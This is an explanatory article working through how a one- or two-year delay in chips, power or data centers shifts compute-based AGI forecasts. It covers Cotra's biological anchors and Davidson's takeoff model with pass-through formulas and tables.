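# How far a one- or two-year hardware delay moves compute-based AGI forecasts

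## What does a hardware delay mean in a forecast based on compute?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system, or a set of them, that can do nearly all the mental work people do. Nobody knows when developers will build it. Forecasters have tried to predict the date using expert surveys, prediction markets, extrapolations of AI companies' revenue, and projections of computing power, or compute. In a compute-based forecast, the forecaster estimates how much compute it would take to train AGI, projects how much developers will have each year, and finds the first year in which they will have enough. The forecast date therefore depends on chips, power and data centers being ready on time.

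Early compute-based forecasts by Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg compared computers with the number of operations the human brain performs each second. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Moravec's 1988 forecast put AGI in 2010, and Kurzweil and Legg, writing around 2000, each chose the late 2020s. Modern versions build on Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra added the computation needed for training. A computer that could run a brain-like program is of little use until someone has found the program, and finding it may take far more computation than running it.

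Compute is useful for forecasting partly because people can count it. *Grokking bioanchors*, a guide to Cotra's report by Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, adds that many neural-network designs became competitive only decades later, when researchers had enough compute, and that models improve fairly regularly as training runs grow. But these forecasts assume that some amount of compute would have produced AGI even with the methods of the base year. If AGI depends on an idea nobody has had yet, a hardware delay may not move the date at all.

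### Requirement, supply and crossing date

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. Developers also need experiment compute for research trials and inference compute for running the trained model, which includes letting it reason longer on one problem. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* cites the group's earlier estimate that research and experiments, rather than final training runs, used most of OpenAI's 2024 R&D compute.

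Forecasters count such quantities in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, because the estimates can range so widely. Cotra told Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that the estimate of the training requirement spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability. At a rate of 3× a year, a model that took nine units of compute to train two years ago takes one unit now. Much of this gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. For example, one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software (Davidson 2023, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*).

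Davidson writes the effective compute of the largest training run as the product of software quality, FLOP per dollar and dollars spent. Because the three multiply, their growth rates add, and the effect of a delay can be calculated from that sum. A companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, shows the same forecast as two lines on a chart. The compute required to train AGI falls as algorithms improve, the compute used in the largest training run rises, and AGI becomes trainable where the lines meet. Dividing the required compute by the algorithmic gain gives the same date as multiplying the largest run's compute by it.

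### What counts as arrival

The main models forecast different events. Cotra's target is transformative AI, meaning software with as much impact on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra makes this concrete as economic growth ten times faster, with the economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. As a proxy for its arrival, Cotra estimates the year in which a developer could afford to train a single model with that potential. Several specialized models might have the same impact sooner, and a lack of data or training environments might delay it after enough compute is available.

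Davidson defines AGI as AI that could readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. "Readily" means that organizations would find the necessary adjustments profitable and could make them within a year. Full automation of those tasks also requires that developers be able to run enough copies of the AI to replace the people doing the work. Those copies need inference compute, so late hardware can delay automation even after a training run has succeeded.

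The AI Futures Model has an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The modelers set the effective compute it needs by extrapolating time horizons measured by the AI evaluation group METR. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. The milestones after the Automated Coder are an AI researcher better than any human and then superintelligence, and a limited supply of compute for experiments constrains the AGI company's progress toward them. A hardware delay that occurs after the Automated Coder arrives does not change that milestone's date, but it may still postpone the later ones.

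So "AGI moves by seven months" is an incomplete statement until one knows which of these events the forecaster had in mind.

### What the delay does to the inputs

A hardware delay here means that physical compute stays flat once, for one or two years, and then grows again at its old rate. After that, compute stays one or two years behind its old path. With a lasting fall in the growth rate, by contrast, the lag keeps widening, so the most distant milestones are delayed the most.

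A one-time hardware delay is easy to confuse with a lasting slowdown in compute growth. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. It projects that AI will reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than it would without the slowdown. These figures estimate the effect of a lasting slowdown, not of a late data center.

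Most of the models have no input called "power" or "buildings", so anyone adding a delay has to choose which input to change. If a chip factory opens late or a new generation of chips slips, the price of compute stops falling, and that price is an explicit input in both Cotra's and Davidson's models. A factory delay may also limit how many chips anyone can buy at any price. A late grid connection or an unfinished data center doesn't change the chip price, but it prevents a developer from running chips it can afford. In Cotra's and Davidson's models, the natural way to represent this is to stop the growth of spending on training runs. In the AI Futures Model, any of these delays can be entered as a change to the leading project's supply of compute, which is in effect its installed stock of working chips.

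Chip performance per dollar can stay flat for a while even when the longer trend is normal. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on November 5, puts its growth at 1.49× a year since 2023, but it barely improved through mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. One flat year in that series is therefore weak evidence of a delay. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so a one-year delay is about half the construction time.

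### The basic formula

Write g_C for the logarithmic growth rate of physical training compute, that is, the natural logarithm of its yearly growth factor, and g_A for the same rate of algorithmic efficiency. On a logarithmic scale, effective compute climbs by g_C + g_A a year. Let G be the distance on that scale between today's effective compute and the requirement. With no delay, the crossing comes after T years, where

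T = G / (g_C + g_A).

Now let physical compute stand still for D years at some point before the crossing. By the new crossing date T′, hardware has had only T′ − D years of growth, while algorithms have had all T′ years. The condition for arrival becomes

g_C × (T′ − D) + g_A × T′ = G.

Solving for T′ and subtracting T gives

**shift = D × g_C / (g_C + g_A).**

The fraction on the right is the pass-through, the months by which the arrival date moves for each month of hardware delay.

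Suppose compute grows 4.5× a year and algorithms improve 3× a year. The natural logarithms of these rates are about 1.50 and 1.10, so the pass-through is 1.50 / (1.50 + 1.10), or about 0.58. A one-year delay then moves the date by about 7 months and a two-year delay by about 14. The one-year figure is 7 months because a one-year freeze leaves effective compute too small by a factor of 4.5 on the original arrival date, and effective compute takes that long to grow by a factor of 4.5 once hardware is growing again and the combined rate is 13.5× a year (4.5 × 3).

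At these growth rates, a one-year hardware delay pushes AGI back by about seven months, however much compute AGI requires. If AGI needs 10,000 times today's effective compute, it arrives in about 42 months without the delay and 49 with it. If it needs 100 million times as much, it arrives in about 85 months without the delay and 92 with it. Forecasters who expect the same growth rates can therefore agree on the effect of a delay even if their estimates of the compute required differ by many orders of magnitude and their AGI dates differ by decades.

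In long forecasts, growth usually slows at some point. If growth rates change over time and the delay pushes back the whole later path of hardware, how far the arrival date moves depends on hardware growth in the months just before the original date and algorithmic growth in the months just after it. Today's rates are a guide only for forecasts in which arrival is near or the trends hold.

The formula also holds only if the freeze ends before AGI arrives. If a two-year freeze begins when AGI is six months away on the old path, algorithms alone close the remaining gap in a little over 14 months, before hardware starts growing again. The date then moves by about 8 months, not the 14 the formula gives. With the rates above, this exception applies whenever AGI was less than about ten months away when a two-year freeze began, or about five months for a one-year freeze.

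Time horizons follow the same rule. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the growth rate of the time horizon is a constant times the sum of the growth rates of training compute and algorithms. The constant cancels, so the pass-through is unchanged if the algorithmic growth rate is fixed.

### Growth rates in late 2026

Epoch AI estimates in its November dashboard that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. Using 5× instead of 4.5× barely changes the shifts, which become 7.1 months for a one-year delay and 14.3 months for a two-year delay. Across the interval, with algorithmic progress held at 3× a year, a one-year delay pushes the forecast back by 6.7 to 7.4 months.

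The algorithmic rate is much shakier. The 3× figure goes back to Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which found that the compute needed for a given performance halved roughly every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. It covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a mass of text. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who worked on that estimate, argued in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that the rate across all phases of training is now nearer 10× a year. Ho's 80% interval runs from 2× to 50×, and Ho cheerfully admits that the guess may change from one day to the next. With compute growing 5× a year, the formula gives:

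| Algorithmic progress per year | Pass-through | Shift from a one-year delay | Shift from a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 0.70 | 8.4 months | 16.8 months |
| 3× | 0.59 | 7.1 months | 14.3 months |
| 10× | 0.41 | 4.9 months | 9.9 months |
| 50× | 0.29 | 3.5 months | 7.0 months |

If Ho's central guess is right, a one-year hardware delay would push the forecast back by five months rather than seven. This uncertainty is far larger than any in the compute figures.

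The effect of a delay also depends on how much of the 5× annual growth in compute stops. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5× a year, which, multiplied by the 1.49× annual gain in performance per dollar, roughly accounts for the total. Assume again that algorithms improve 3× a year. If a late chip generation stopped only the gain in performance per dollar, and spending kept rising, a one-year slip would move the date by less than two months. If spending on training runs stopped growing for a year while performance per dollar kept improving, the date would move by about five and a half months.

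Developers can also train for longer on the chips they have. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* estimates that training time grows 1.4× a year. If that growth continued through a one-year freeze in chips, the freeze would move the forecast by 5.6 months instead of 7.1. But runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense, and developers will reach that length around 2027 if the trend holds.

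The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5× a year. Leading labs' compute has grown faster because they have taken a larger share of the world's supply. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, their growth will probably depend more directly on total chip production once that share is large. If training compute slowed to 2.5× a year, AGI would come later on any of these forecasts, but a one-year freeze would delay it by only another five and a half months, because the freeze would prevent less growth.

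### The assumption about algorithms

All of these figures assume that algorithms keep improving at the old rate while hardware does not improve. That is doubtful, because researchers test new algorithms on the same chips that are delayed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) also presents evidence that much of the measured progress came from the growth of compute. If algorithms stopped improving too, the pass-through would be 1 and a two-year hardware delay would move the forecast back by the full two years.

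The formula could also overstate the shift. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) predicts that when compute runs short, more investment in algorithms will make up part of the loss. Software-only acceleration, in which AI improves AI software faster and faster without any growth in hardware, would reduce the shift further.

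## How far does the biological anchors forecast move?

Cotra first estimated how much compute transformative AI would require with 2020 methods, then projected how much would be available. On the inputs Cotra chose in 2020, a one-year hardware delay pushes transformative AI back by about eight or nine months if it was due before the early 2040s. If it was due just after that, the shift is only five or six months, because spending has reached a ceiling by then and a late start on spending no longer matters.

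### The requirement

Cotra treated the human brain as the one working example of general intelligence and asked how much computation went into making it. That question has several defensible answers, and the model uses six, called anchors.

The lifetime anchor counts the computation one brain does while growing up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, 10⁹ seconds (about 32 years) is 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised this about a thousandfold, partly because AI models need far more practice than people do. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, trained on the equivalent of 10,000 human lifetimes of experience. Cotra also ruled out values near AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP, reasoning that some company would already have trained a transformative model if so little were enough. After that correction, the median is 10²⁸ FLOP.

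At the other extreme, the evolution anchor counts the computation in every nervous system since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that 10²¹ animals were alive at any moment over 10¹⁶ seconds, each with roughly the computing power of a nematode worm, or about 10⁴ FLOP per second. The total is 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Three neural-network anchors start by assuming that the finished model runs on about ten times the brain's computation and has about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Larger networks need more training examples, and Cotra extrapolated how many from existing networks. The computation needed for each example depends on the "effective horizon length", which is roughly how much experience the model has to go through before it is clear whether a change made it better or worse. That may be a single word for writing grammatical English, or years for learning a new profession.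 The short, medium and long versions of the anchor use typical horizons of 32 seconds, nine hours and one year. This is the only difference between them, and their medians range from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP.

The genome anchor also assumes a long horizon, but it sets the model's parameter count at only about 750 million, the number of bytes in the human genome.

| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight | Requirement halves every | Most that algorithms can ever save |
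|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 3.5 years | 100× |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% | 3 years | 100× |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 3 years | 1,000× |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2 years | 1,000× |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% | 2 years | 10,000× |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2 years | 100,000× |

The weights add up to 90%. Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that every anchor is too low, and assumed that in that case nobody builds transformative AI this century. A hardware delay can't change that part of the forecast.

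### The compute a developer can afford

In the original model, a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, and the price of compute then halves every 2.5 years until it has fallen about a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy, which grows 3% a year. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, Cotra chose 1% by comparing AI with megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program, which cost around 0.5% of US GDP for four years, and reasoning that AI would be worth more.

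Algorithmic progress then lowers the requirement at the rates in the table. In Epoch AI's summary, the combined model gives an 8% chance that transformative AI is affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052.

### A delay before spending reaches its ceiling

In the early years, cheaper compute adds 0.4 doublings a year and higher spending adds 0.5, so physical training compute grows by 0.9 doublings a year, or about 1.87×. Algorithmic progress adds the equivalent of 0.5 doublings a year if it halves the compute requirement every two years, and 0.33 if it halves it every three.

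If the price decline and the growth of spending both stop for a year, the pass-through is 0.9 / 1.4, or 0.64, at the faster algorithmic rate and 0.9 / 1.23, or 0.73, at the slower rate. A one-year delay therefore shifts the forecast by 7.7 to 8.8 months, and a two-year delay shifts it by 15.4 to 17.5 months.

A delay that affects only one of the two inputs moves the forecast date about half as far. If chips stop getting cheaper for a year while budgets keep growing, the date moves by 3.4 to 3.9 months. If spending stalls because developers have no finished data centers to spend their money on, while prices keep falling, the date moves by 4.3 to 4.9 months.

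### A delay after spending reaches its ceiling

One percent of US GDP was a little over $200 billion in 2020 and would be roughly $240 billion in 2025 at 3% growth. A training budget that starts at $1 billion and doubles every two years reaches this rising ceiling in about 2042.

If spending stalled for a year in the 2020s, it would reach the ceiling in about 2043 instead. After that, spending would be the same as it would have been without the stall, because the ceiling depends on GDP, which is not delayed. The stall would therefore not affect the forecast for later arrival dates.

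The price of compute reaches no such ceiling in the 2040s, so after a one-year slip it stays a year behind. The continuing fall in price (0.4 doublings a year), algorithmic progress (0.33 to 0.5) and GDP growth (0.04) make up the shortfall. A one-year slip in price therefore moves the forecast later by 0.4 / 0.94 to 0.4 / 0.78 of a year, which is 5.1 to 6.2 months. A two-year slip moves it by 10.2 to 12.4 months.

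Algorithmic progress also has a limit in the model, and once it stops, only falling prices and rising GDP are left to close the gap. The same delay in price then pushes the forecast back by almost 11 months. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* has the price reaching its minimum about 50 years into the forecast, after which rising GDP is the only source of growth. By that stage even a delayed price has reached the minimum, so the delay no longer moves the forecast.

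| When transformative AI was due | What is still growing | Shift from a one-year delay | Shift from a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before about 2042 | Spending, price-performance, algorithms | 7.7–8.8 months | 15.4–17.5 months |
| After spending reaches its ceiling | Price-performance, algorithms, GDP | 5.1–6.2 months | 10.2–12.4 months |
| After algorithms reach their limit too | Price-performance, GDP | 10.8 months | 21.7 months |
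| After price reaches its floor | GDP | None | None |

The compute requirement affects the size of the shift here, unlike in a forecast with constant growth rates, because it determines which of these periods the arrival date falls in. In a rough calculation with sharp limits, the short-horizon anchor's median becomes affordable in about 2037, the genome and medium-horizon medians in about 2044, and the long-horizon median in the early 2060s. The delay moves the short-horizon date by almost nine months, the medium-horizon date by five and the long-horizon date by nearly eleven. The five-month figure applies to the medium-horizon anchor only briefly, because algorithmic progress, at one halving every two years, reaches its thousandfold limit after 20 years, in about 2045.

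The real model is smoother than this. *Transformative AI and Compute* describes all three trends as logistic curves, which level off gradually, so the shift would change gradually from one figure to the next over several years.

The ceiling result calls for caution because it depends on the ceiling being financial. If the limit in the 2040s were the number of chips or the supply of power, a year's delay in building factories and power stations could still be a year's delay then. The other reason for caution is that everything now depends on the price forecast, which, according to *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, Cotra considers pretty unreliable after 2040.

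Prices might also keep falling even if a generation of chips is late. *Transformative AI and Compute* breaks down Cotra's case for a 144-fold improvement over about 20 years: a factor of 3 from better transistors, a factor of 6 from chips designed for deep learning, and a factor of 8 from cheaper production, as manufacturers spread their research costs over more chips and gain from scale. Cheaper production makes up about 40% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and it doesn't require a new chip. If production kept getting cheaper at that rate during the delay, the shift after the ceiling would be only three or four months.

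### The change in probability

Cotra's model gives a probability for each year, so a delay can also be measured by how much it lowers the probability for a fixed date. The probability rises from 8% in 2030 to 47% in 2050, an average of about two percentage points a year, though the rise is closer to one and a half points a year near 2050. A shift of five or six months therefore lowers the 2050 probability by a little under one point, to about 46%. Even the eleven-month shift would lower it by less than two points. A two-year delay doubles these reductions.

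The probability of arrival by 2030 also falls by about one point. The model gives roughly 5% by 2028 and 9% by 2031, and hardware delays have a larger effect in those years, before the ceiling is reached. A one-point loss from about 8% is a much bigger relative change than a one-point loss from 47%, so the delay matters more to someone who cares mainly about very early arrival than to someone planning around the median.

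The effect of a delay is tiny next to the disagreement about how much compute AGI requires. A one-year freeze leaves a developer with 1.87 times less training compute, or 0.27 orders of magnitude. The medians of the lifetime and evolution anchors are 13 orders of magnitude apart, a gap 48 times as large. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists the medians from Cotra's alternative runs as 2040 with aggressive assumptions, 2050 as the best guess and 2090 with conservative assumptions. Cotra later moved the best guess from 2050 to 2040, an update that Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* dates to August 2022. That revision was about fifteen times as large as the shift from a one-year delay.

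### The error about algorithms

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) argues that the model's median now looks some 20 years too late because Cotra badly underestimated algorithmic progress, though her estimates of spending and the price of compute were fairly close. The model assumed an improvement of about 30% a year, but the measured rate was about 200%, a tripling each year.

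Cotra had acknowledged that this part of the model had the least research behind it. The main source was Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which tracked how much compute it took to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. By 2019 that amount had fallen by a factor of 44, halving about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to two or three years because researchers can optimize directly for a narrow benchmark but can't yet measure progress toward a transformative model. The adjustment went in the wrong direction. Astral Codex Ten explains that measured progress varies by an order of magnitude with the difficulty of the task, and that frontier AI turned out to have much more room for improvement than image classification.

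A hardware delay moves the forecast less when algorithms improve faster. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, it contributes 1.58 doublings a year instead of 0.33 to 0.5. With Cotra's price and spending inputs unchanged, the pass-through before the ceiling falls to 0.9 / 2.48, or 0.36. A one-year delay then pushes the forecast back 4.3 months instead of eight or nine, and a two-year delay pushes it back 8.7 months. After the ceiling, a one-year price slip pushes it back less than two and a half months.

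But this correction changes only one of the two growth rates, and physical compute also grew faster than 1.87× a year. The retrospective, which uses figures that John Crox compiled from Epoch AI's data, puts that growth at 3.6×, partly because developers trained for longer, which the model had left out. With both measured rates, effective compute grows 10.7× a year and the pass-through is 0.54. A one-year delay then moves the forecast back by about six and a half months, and a two-year delay by about 13. Underestimating both rates made the forecast date much too late, but the two errors partly cancel when estimating the effect of a delay, because that effect depends on the ratio between the rates.

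The measured rate is also too fast for the model's limit on algorithmic progress. At 3× a year, six years of progress reduce the compute needed for training by a factor of about 700. The medium-horizon anchor allows a total reduction of 1,000× by 2100. If a user enters the new rate without raising the limit, algorithms stop improving almost at once, and all remaining progress has to come from hardware. The pass-through would then rise to 1, and a one-year hardware delay would delay the forecast by a full year. The 4.3- and 6.5-month figures assume a higher limit.

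At today's growth rates, spending would also reach its ceiling much sooner. If Cotra's $1 billion training run of 2025 grew at the recent 3.5× a year, it would reach 1% of US GDP in 2029. If the forecast arrival date is later than that, a delay in spending would again not change it. With algorithms improving 3× a year and performance per dollar improving 1.49×, a one-year delay in chip price-performance would push the date back about three months. No one knows whether investors would stop at 1%, but some ceiling on spending looks much more relevant to a forecast for the 2030s than it did in 2020.

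### Inputs from a forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides independent inputs for Cotra's model. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events. Some of the tournament's questions matched parts of the model closely enough for Hadshar to use the answers in it. The range below runs from the most aggressive to the most conservative version of the superforecasters' median and serves as a 90% confidence interval. The shifts come from the pass-through formula and apply while spending and algorithms are still growing.

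| Inputs | Price halves every | Spending doubles every | Requirement halves every | Chance by 2050 | Shift from a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2.5 years | 2 years | 2–3.5 years | about 46% | 7.7–9.1 months |
| Tournament, median | 4.1 years | 8.4 years | 1.6 years | about 20% | 4.4 months |
| Tournament, aggressive | 2.6 years | 6.7 years | 1.5 years | about 32% | 5.3 months |
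| Tournament, conservative | 7.5 years | 11.2 years | 3.4 years | about 7% | 5.2 months |

The superforecasters expected slower hardware progress and faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, and both reduce how much of a hardware delay passes through to the forecast. They also expected spending to grow slowly, which accounts for more of the gap between their forecast and Cotra's than any other input. Slow spending growth is also why a delay has less effect at first, since a one-year freeze prevents less growth.

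With the tournament's inputs, the model's median date for transformative AI is around 2090. A one-year hardware delay moves that date by the full twelve months, although the formula with the starting rates gives less than five months. This is because Hadshar kept Cotra's limits on algorithmic progress. At one halving every 1.6 years, even the evolution anchor's 100,000-fold allowance runs out in the early 2050s, and for the following decades the forecast depends on hardware alone. Spending starts at only $35 million and never gets near its ceiling this century. The change in probability is still small, because the chance of transformative AI rises from 20% in 2050 to 60% in 2100, or 0.8 percentage points a year.

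These inputs are useful for testing the model, but they are poor evidence about the world. Hadshar notes that the forecasts for compute prices and the cost of the largest training run were already wrong by 2023. Spending on training runs has recently doubled in less than seven months, compared with 8.4 years in the inputs. The superforecasters themselves put the chance of transformative AI by 2070 at 3.75%, while the model gives about 35% with their inputs.

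*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* argues that Cotra was too optimistic about chips, and that prices will halve every three or four years at best. A halving time of 3.5 years makes the forecast later, but a one-year delay then moves it slightly less, by 7.3 to 8.4 months before the ceiling and 4.1 to 5.2 months after it. The comment also objects that the model treats these growth rates as single numbers, which makes the final distribution too narrow. This second objection matters more for the effect of a delay, because the growth rates determine nearly all of that effect.

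### Moore's law and new paradigms

Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, argued that the whole model was essentially just the assumption that chips will keep improving exponentially, as Moore's law predicts. If so, a delay in chips should push the forecast back by almost as much. Astral Codex Ten replies that continued chip progress was one of many background assumptions, and that AI now seems likely to arrive before that assumption fails.

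The model's arithmetic supports each side for a different period. Before 2042, falling prices supply only 0.4 of the 1.2 to 1.4 doublings a year, so a hardware delay matters little. In the 2050s and 2060s, with spending at its ceiling and algorithms close to their limits, falling prices supply about 90% of the remaining growth. Nostalgebraist's description fits those later decades well but is a poor fit for a forecast of the 2030s. Nostalgebraist also briefly pointed out how little research lay behind the algorithmic forecast, and this turned out to be the more important criticism.

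Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, distrusted the anchors and expected a new paradigm to make the compute estimates irrelevant, in which case a chip delay might hardly matter. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* responds that he is mostly criticizing assumptions about how developers will build transformative AI that Cotra's report does not make. Astral Codex Ten adds that no such paradigm shift has happened as of 2026 and that progress has remained fairly smooth and measurable.

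Yudkowsky's argument still affects how far a delay moves the forecast, because AI could arrive by whichever route is faster. Suppose half the chance of arrival in a given year comes from scaling up known methods and half from an idea that needs no more compute than developers already have. A delay that sets the first route back six months would then move the overall forecast by only about three months, provided that finding the idea doesn't depend on the delayed chips.

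Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defends using the model more modestly, to set a soft upper bound on when transformative AI will arrive. If training one enormous network is the brute-force way to build it, the bound is the date when a developer can afford that training. Read this way, a hardware delay pushes back the bound by the months calculated above but may move the expected date less.

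## How far does the compute-centric takeoff model move?

With the growth rates in Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model, a one-year hardware delay postpones full automation by about seven or eight months and a two-year delay by 14 to 17, whether hardware stalls before AI has begun to speed up research or while it is doing so. In Cotra's model, AI has no effect on the pace of progress before it becomes transformative. Davidson's model extends the biological anchors by letting weaker AI speed up the research and economic growth that lead to AGI. A hardware delay could then have a larger effect, because it also holds back AI that would have sped up progress, or a smaller one, because AI might quickly recover the lost time. At Davidson's growth rates, both of these effects are small.

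These figures come from arithmetic on the model's published growth rates, not from running the model. Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy includes no simulation of a one-time hardware delay.

### How AI speeds up its own development

Davidson measures progress by the share of cognitive tasks that AI can do, weighting each task by what people earned from it in 2020. This share rises with the effective compute of the largest training run. In the best-guess scenario, training AI that can do 20% of tasks takes 10³² FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and training AGI takes 10³⁶.

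The evidence that this gap is four orders of magnitude is thin. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger than GPT-2's, and Davidson guesses that two more jumps of that size would cross the gap, putting it at about five orders of magnitude. The relation between brain size and IQ in people suggests one or two. Davidson considers anything from one to eight plausible.

Research makes both hardware and software better, with diminishing returns. Davidson fitted the returns to past data:

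**FLOP per dollar ∝ (cumulative hardware research)^5**

**software quality ∝ (cumulative software research)^1.25**

Doubling all the hardware research ever done makes compute 32 times cheaper, while doubling all software research makes algorithms about 2.4 times more efficient. But cumulative hardware research was growing by only about 5% a year, against roughly 20% for software, so both technologies were improving by about a quarter each year.

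AI adds to the research. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical guide, sets out three production functions, for ordinary goods, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, human labor and effective compute. If AI can do a fraction x of the tasks, people move to the tasks that remain, and yearly output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x). With unlimited AI workers, it rises by at most

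**1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)**

where ρ describes how far the unautomated tasks hold up the rest. Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. Automating half the tasks would then raise research output between twofold and eightfold. The full model lowers this somewhat, because some tasks need machines and neither people nor AI can do them.

Increased spending also speeds up AI progress. Once AI can automate about 6% of tasks, investors and governments "wake up" to its value, and spending on chips and research rises about as fast as the industry can absorb it.

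In the best-guess scenario, help from AI cuts the time between 20% and 100% automation from about 12 years to about five. With that help, full automation arrives in 2044, six years sooner than Cotra's method gives for a comparable requirement.

### Where hardware enters

The physical compute of the largest training run depends on the price of compute, the number of chips in the world and the share of them that one developer can use at once. After the wake-up, FLOP per dollar at first doubles about every three years, a continuous growth rate of 23%. World chip output grows 22% a year. The full *Takeoff speeds report* gets the 22% by averaging rough ranges based on the growth of the chipmaker TSMC, wartime munitions production and the two to five years it takes to build a chip factory. Software improves 31% a year. Together, these three trends raise effective compute at a continuous rate of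 76% a year, or about a third of an order of magnitude.

The share of the world's chips used in one run can grow much faster, at about 75% a year, until it reaches a limit of roughly 10%. When Davidson wrote, the largest run was so small that this share could still grow by three or four orders of magnitude. He expected one or two of those to remain by 2030.

A hardware shortage can also slow the search for better algorithms, because software researchers need physical compute to run experiments.

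Finally, developers need chips to run the AI workers. This rarely limits automation in the model, because the compute needed to train AGI at 10³⁶ FLOP could run about ten trillion copies of it. But if AGI needs less than about 10²⁸ FLOP, developers may not be able to run enough copies to speed up research much.

### A delay before the feedback starts

In the original interactive version of the model, effective compute grows about 2.5× a year in the early period, including a factor of about 1.3 from software. If physical compute doesn't grow for a year, the largest training run is smaller than it would have been by a factor of about 1.9. Making up that shortfall at the old rate takes about eight and a half months, or about 17 months after a two-year freeze.

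Part of this early growth comes from using a larger share of the world's chips for a single run. That share has a limit, like the spending ceiling in Cotra's model, and once developers reach it, a late start no longer matters. If AGI arrives after that point, only the lost year of chip production and price improvement delays it, and the shift falls to about seven months, or 14 months for a two-year delay.

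The feedback does not change the length of this delay, because how much AI speeds up research depends on its capability rather than the date. Developers make up the lost effective compute seven months late, so they also reach each later milestone seven months late. Going from 20% to 100% automation still takes about five years.

### A delay between 20% and 100% automation

The effect of a freeze during the crossing is harder to work out because the rate of progress keeps changing. Davidson offers a simple model that reproduces the speed-up in the full simulation, and we can also use it to trace a delay. In this model, the rate of progress is inversely proportional to the share of tasks that AI can't yet do, so when half the tasks remain, progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI.

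Write u for the remaining share and t for the years since AI reached 20%. At 76% a year, four orders of magnitude take about 12 years without AI's help, which matches the full simulation. The share of tasks remaining then follows

**u² = 0.64 − 0.133 × t**

and reaches zero after 4.8 years, close to the five years in the full simulation.

If hardware stalls for a year just as AI reaches 20% automation, only software's 31 of the 76 percentage points of growth remain, so u² falls by 0.054 that year instead of 0.133. At the end of the year, AI can do about 24% of tasks rather than 29%. The rest of the crossing takes 4.4 years, for a total of 5.4 years, which is 7.1 months longer than without the delay.

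If the same freeze starts when AI can do 60% of tasks, full automation again comes 7.1 months late. The shortfall after a year is much larger, with AI able to do about two-thirds of tasks instead of 84%, but progress is by then so fast that AI soon makes up the shortfall. A two-year freeze delays full automation by 14.2 months in either case.

The shift does depend on what stops:

| What stops between 20% and 100% automation | Shift from a one-year delay | Shift from a two-year delay |
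|---|---|---|
| All growth in physical compute | 7.1 months | 14.2 months |
| Only improvement in FLOP per dollar | 3.6 months | 7.3 months |
| Only growth in world chip output | 3.5 months | 6.9 months |
| All growth in physical compute, with software progress at half speed | 9.6 months | 19.1 months |

These figures apply when the largest run already uses as much of the world's compute as it can. If AGI arrives while that share is still rising, effective compute is growing 151% a year, and a one-year stall in chip output and price delays AGI by only 3.6 months. Developers short of new chips can take over more of the existing ones. The *Takeoff speeds report* describes a hypothetical large buyer that takes most of TSMC's or Nvidia's output for a year and makes its training run 100 times bigger.

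An unfinished data center or a missing power connection is worse in this situation, because the developer has nowhere to put the extra chips. If the share stops growing along with the other physical inputs, the forecast slips by about nine and a half months.

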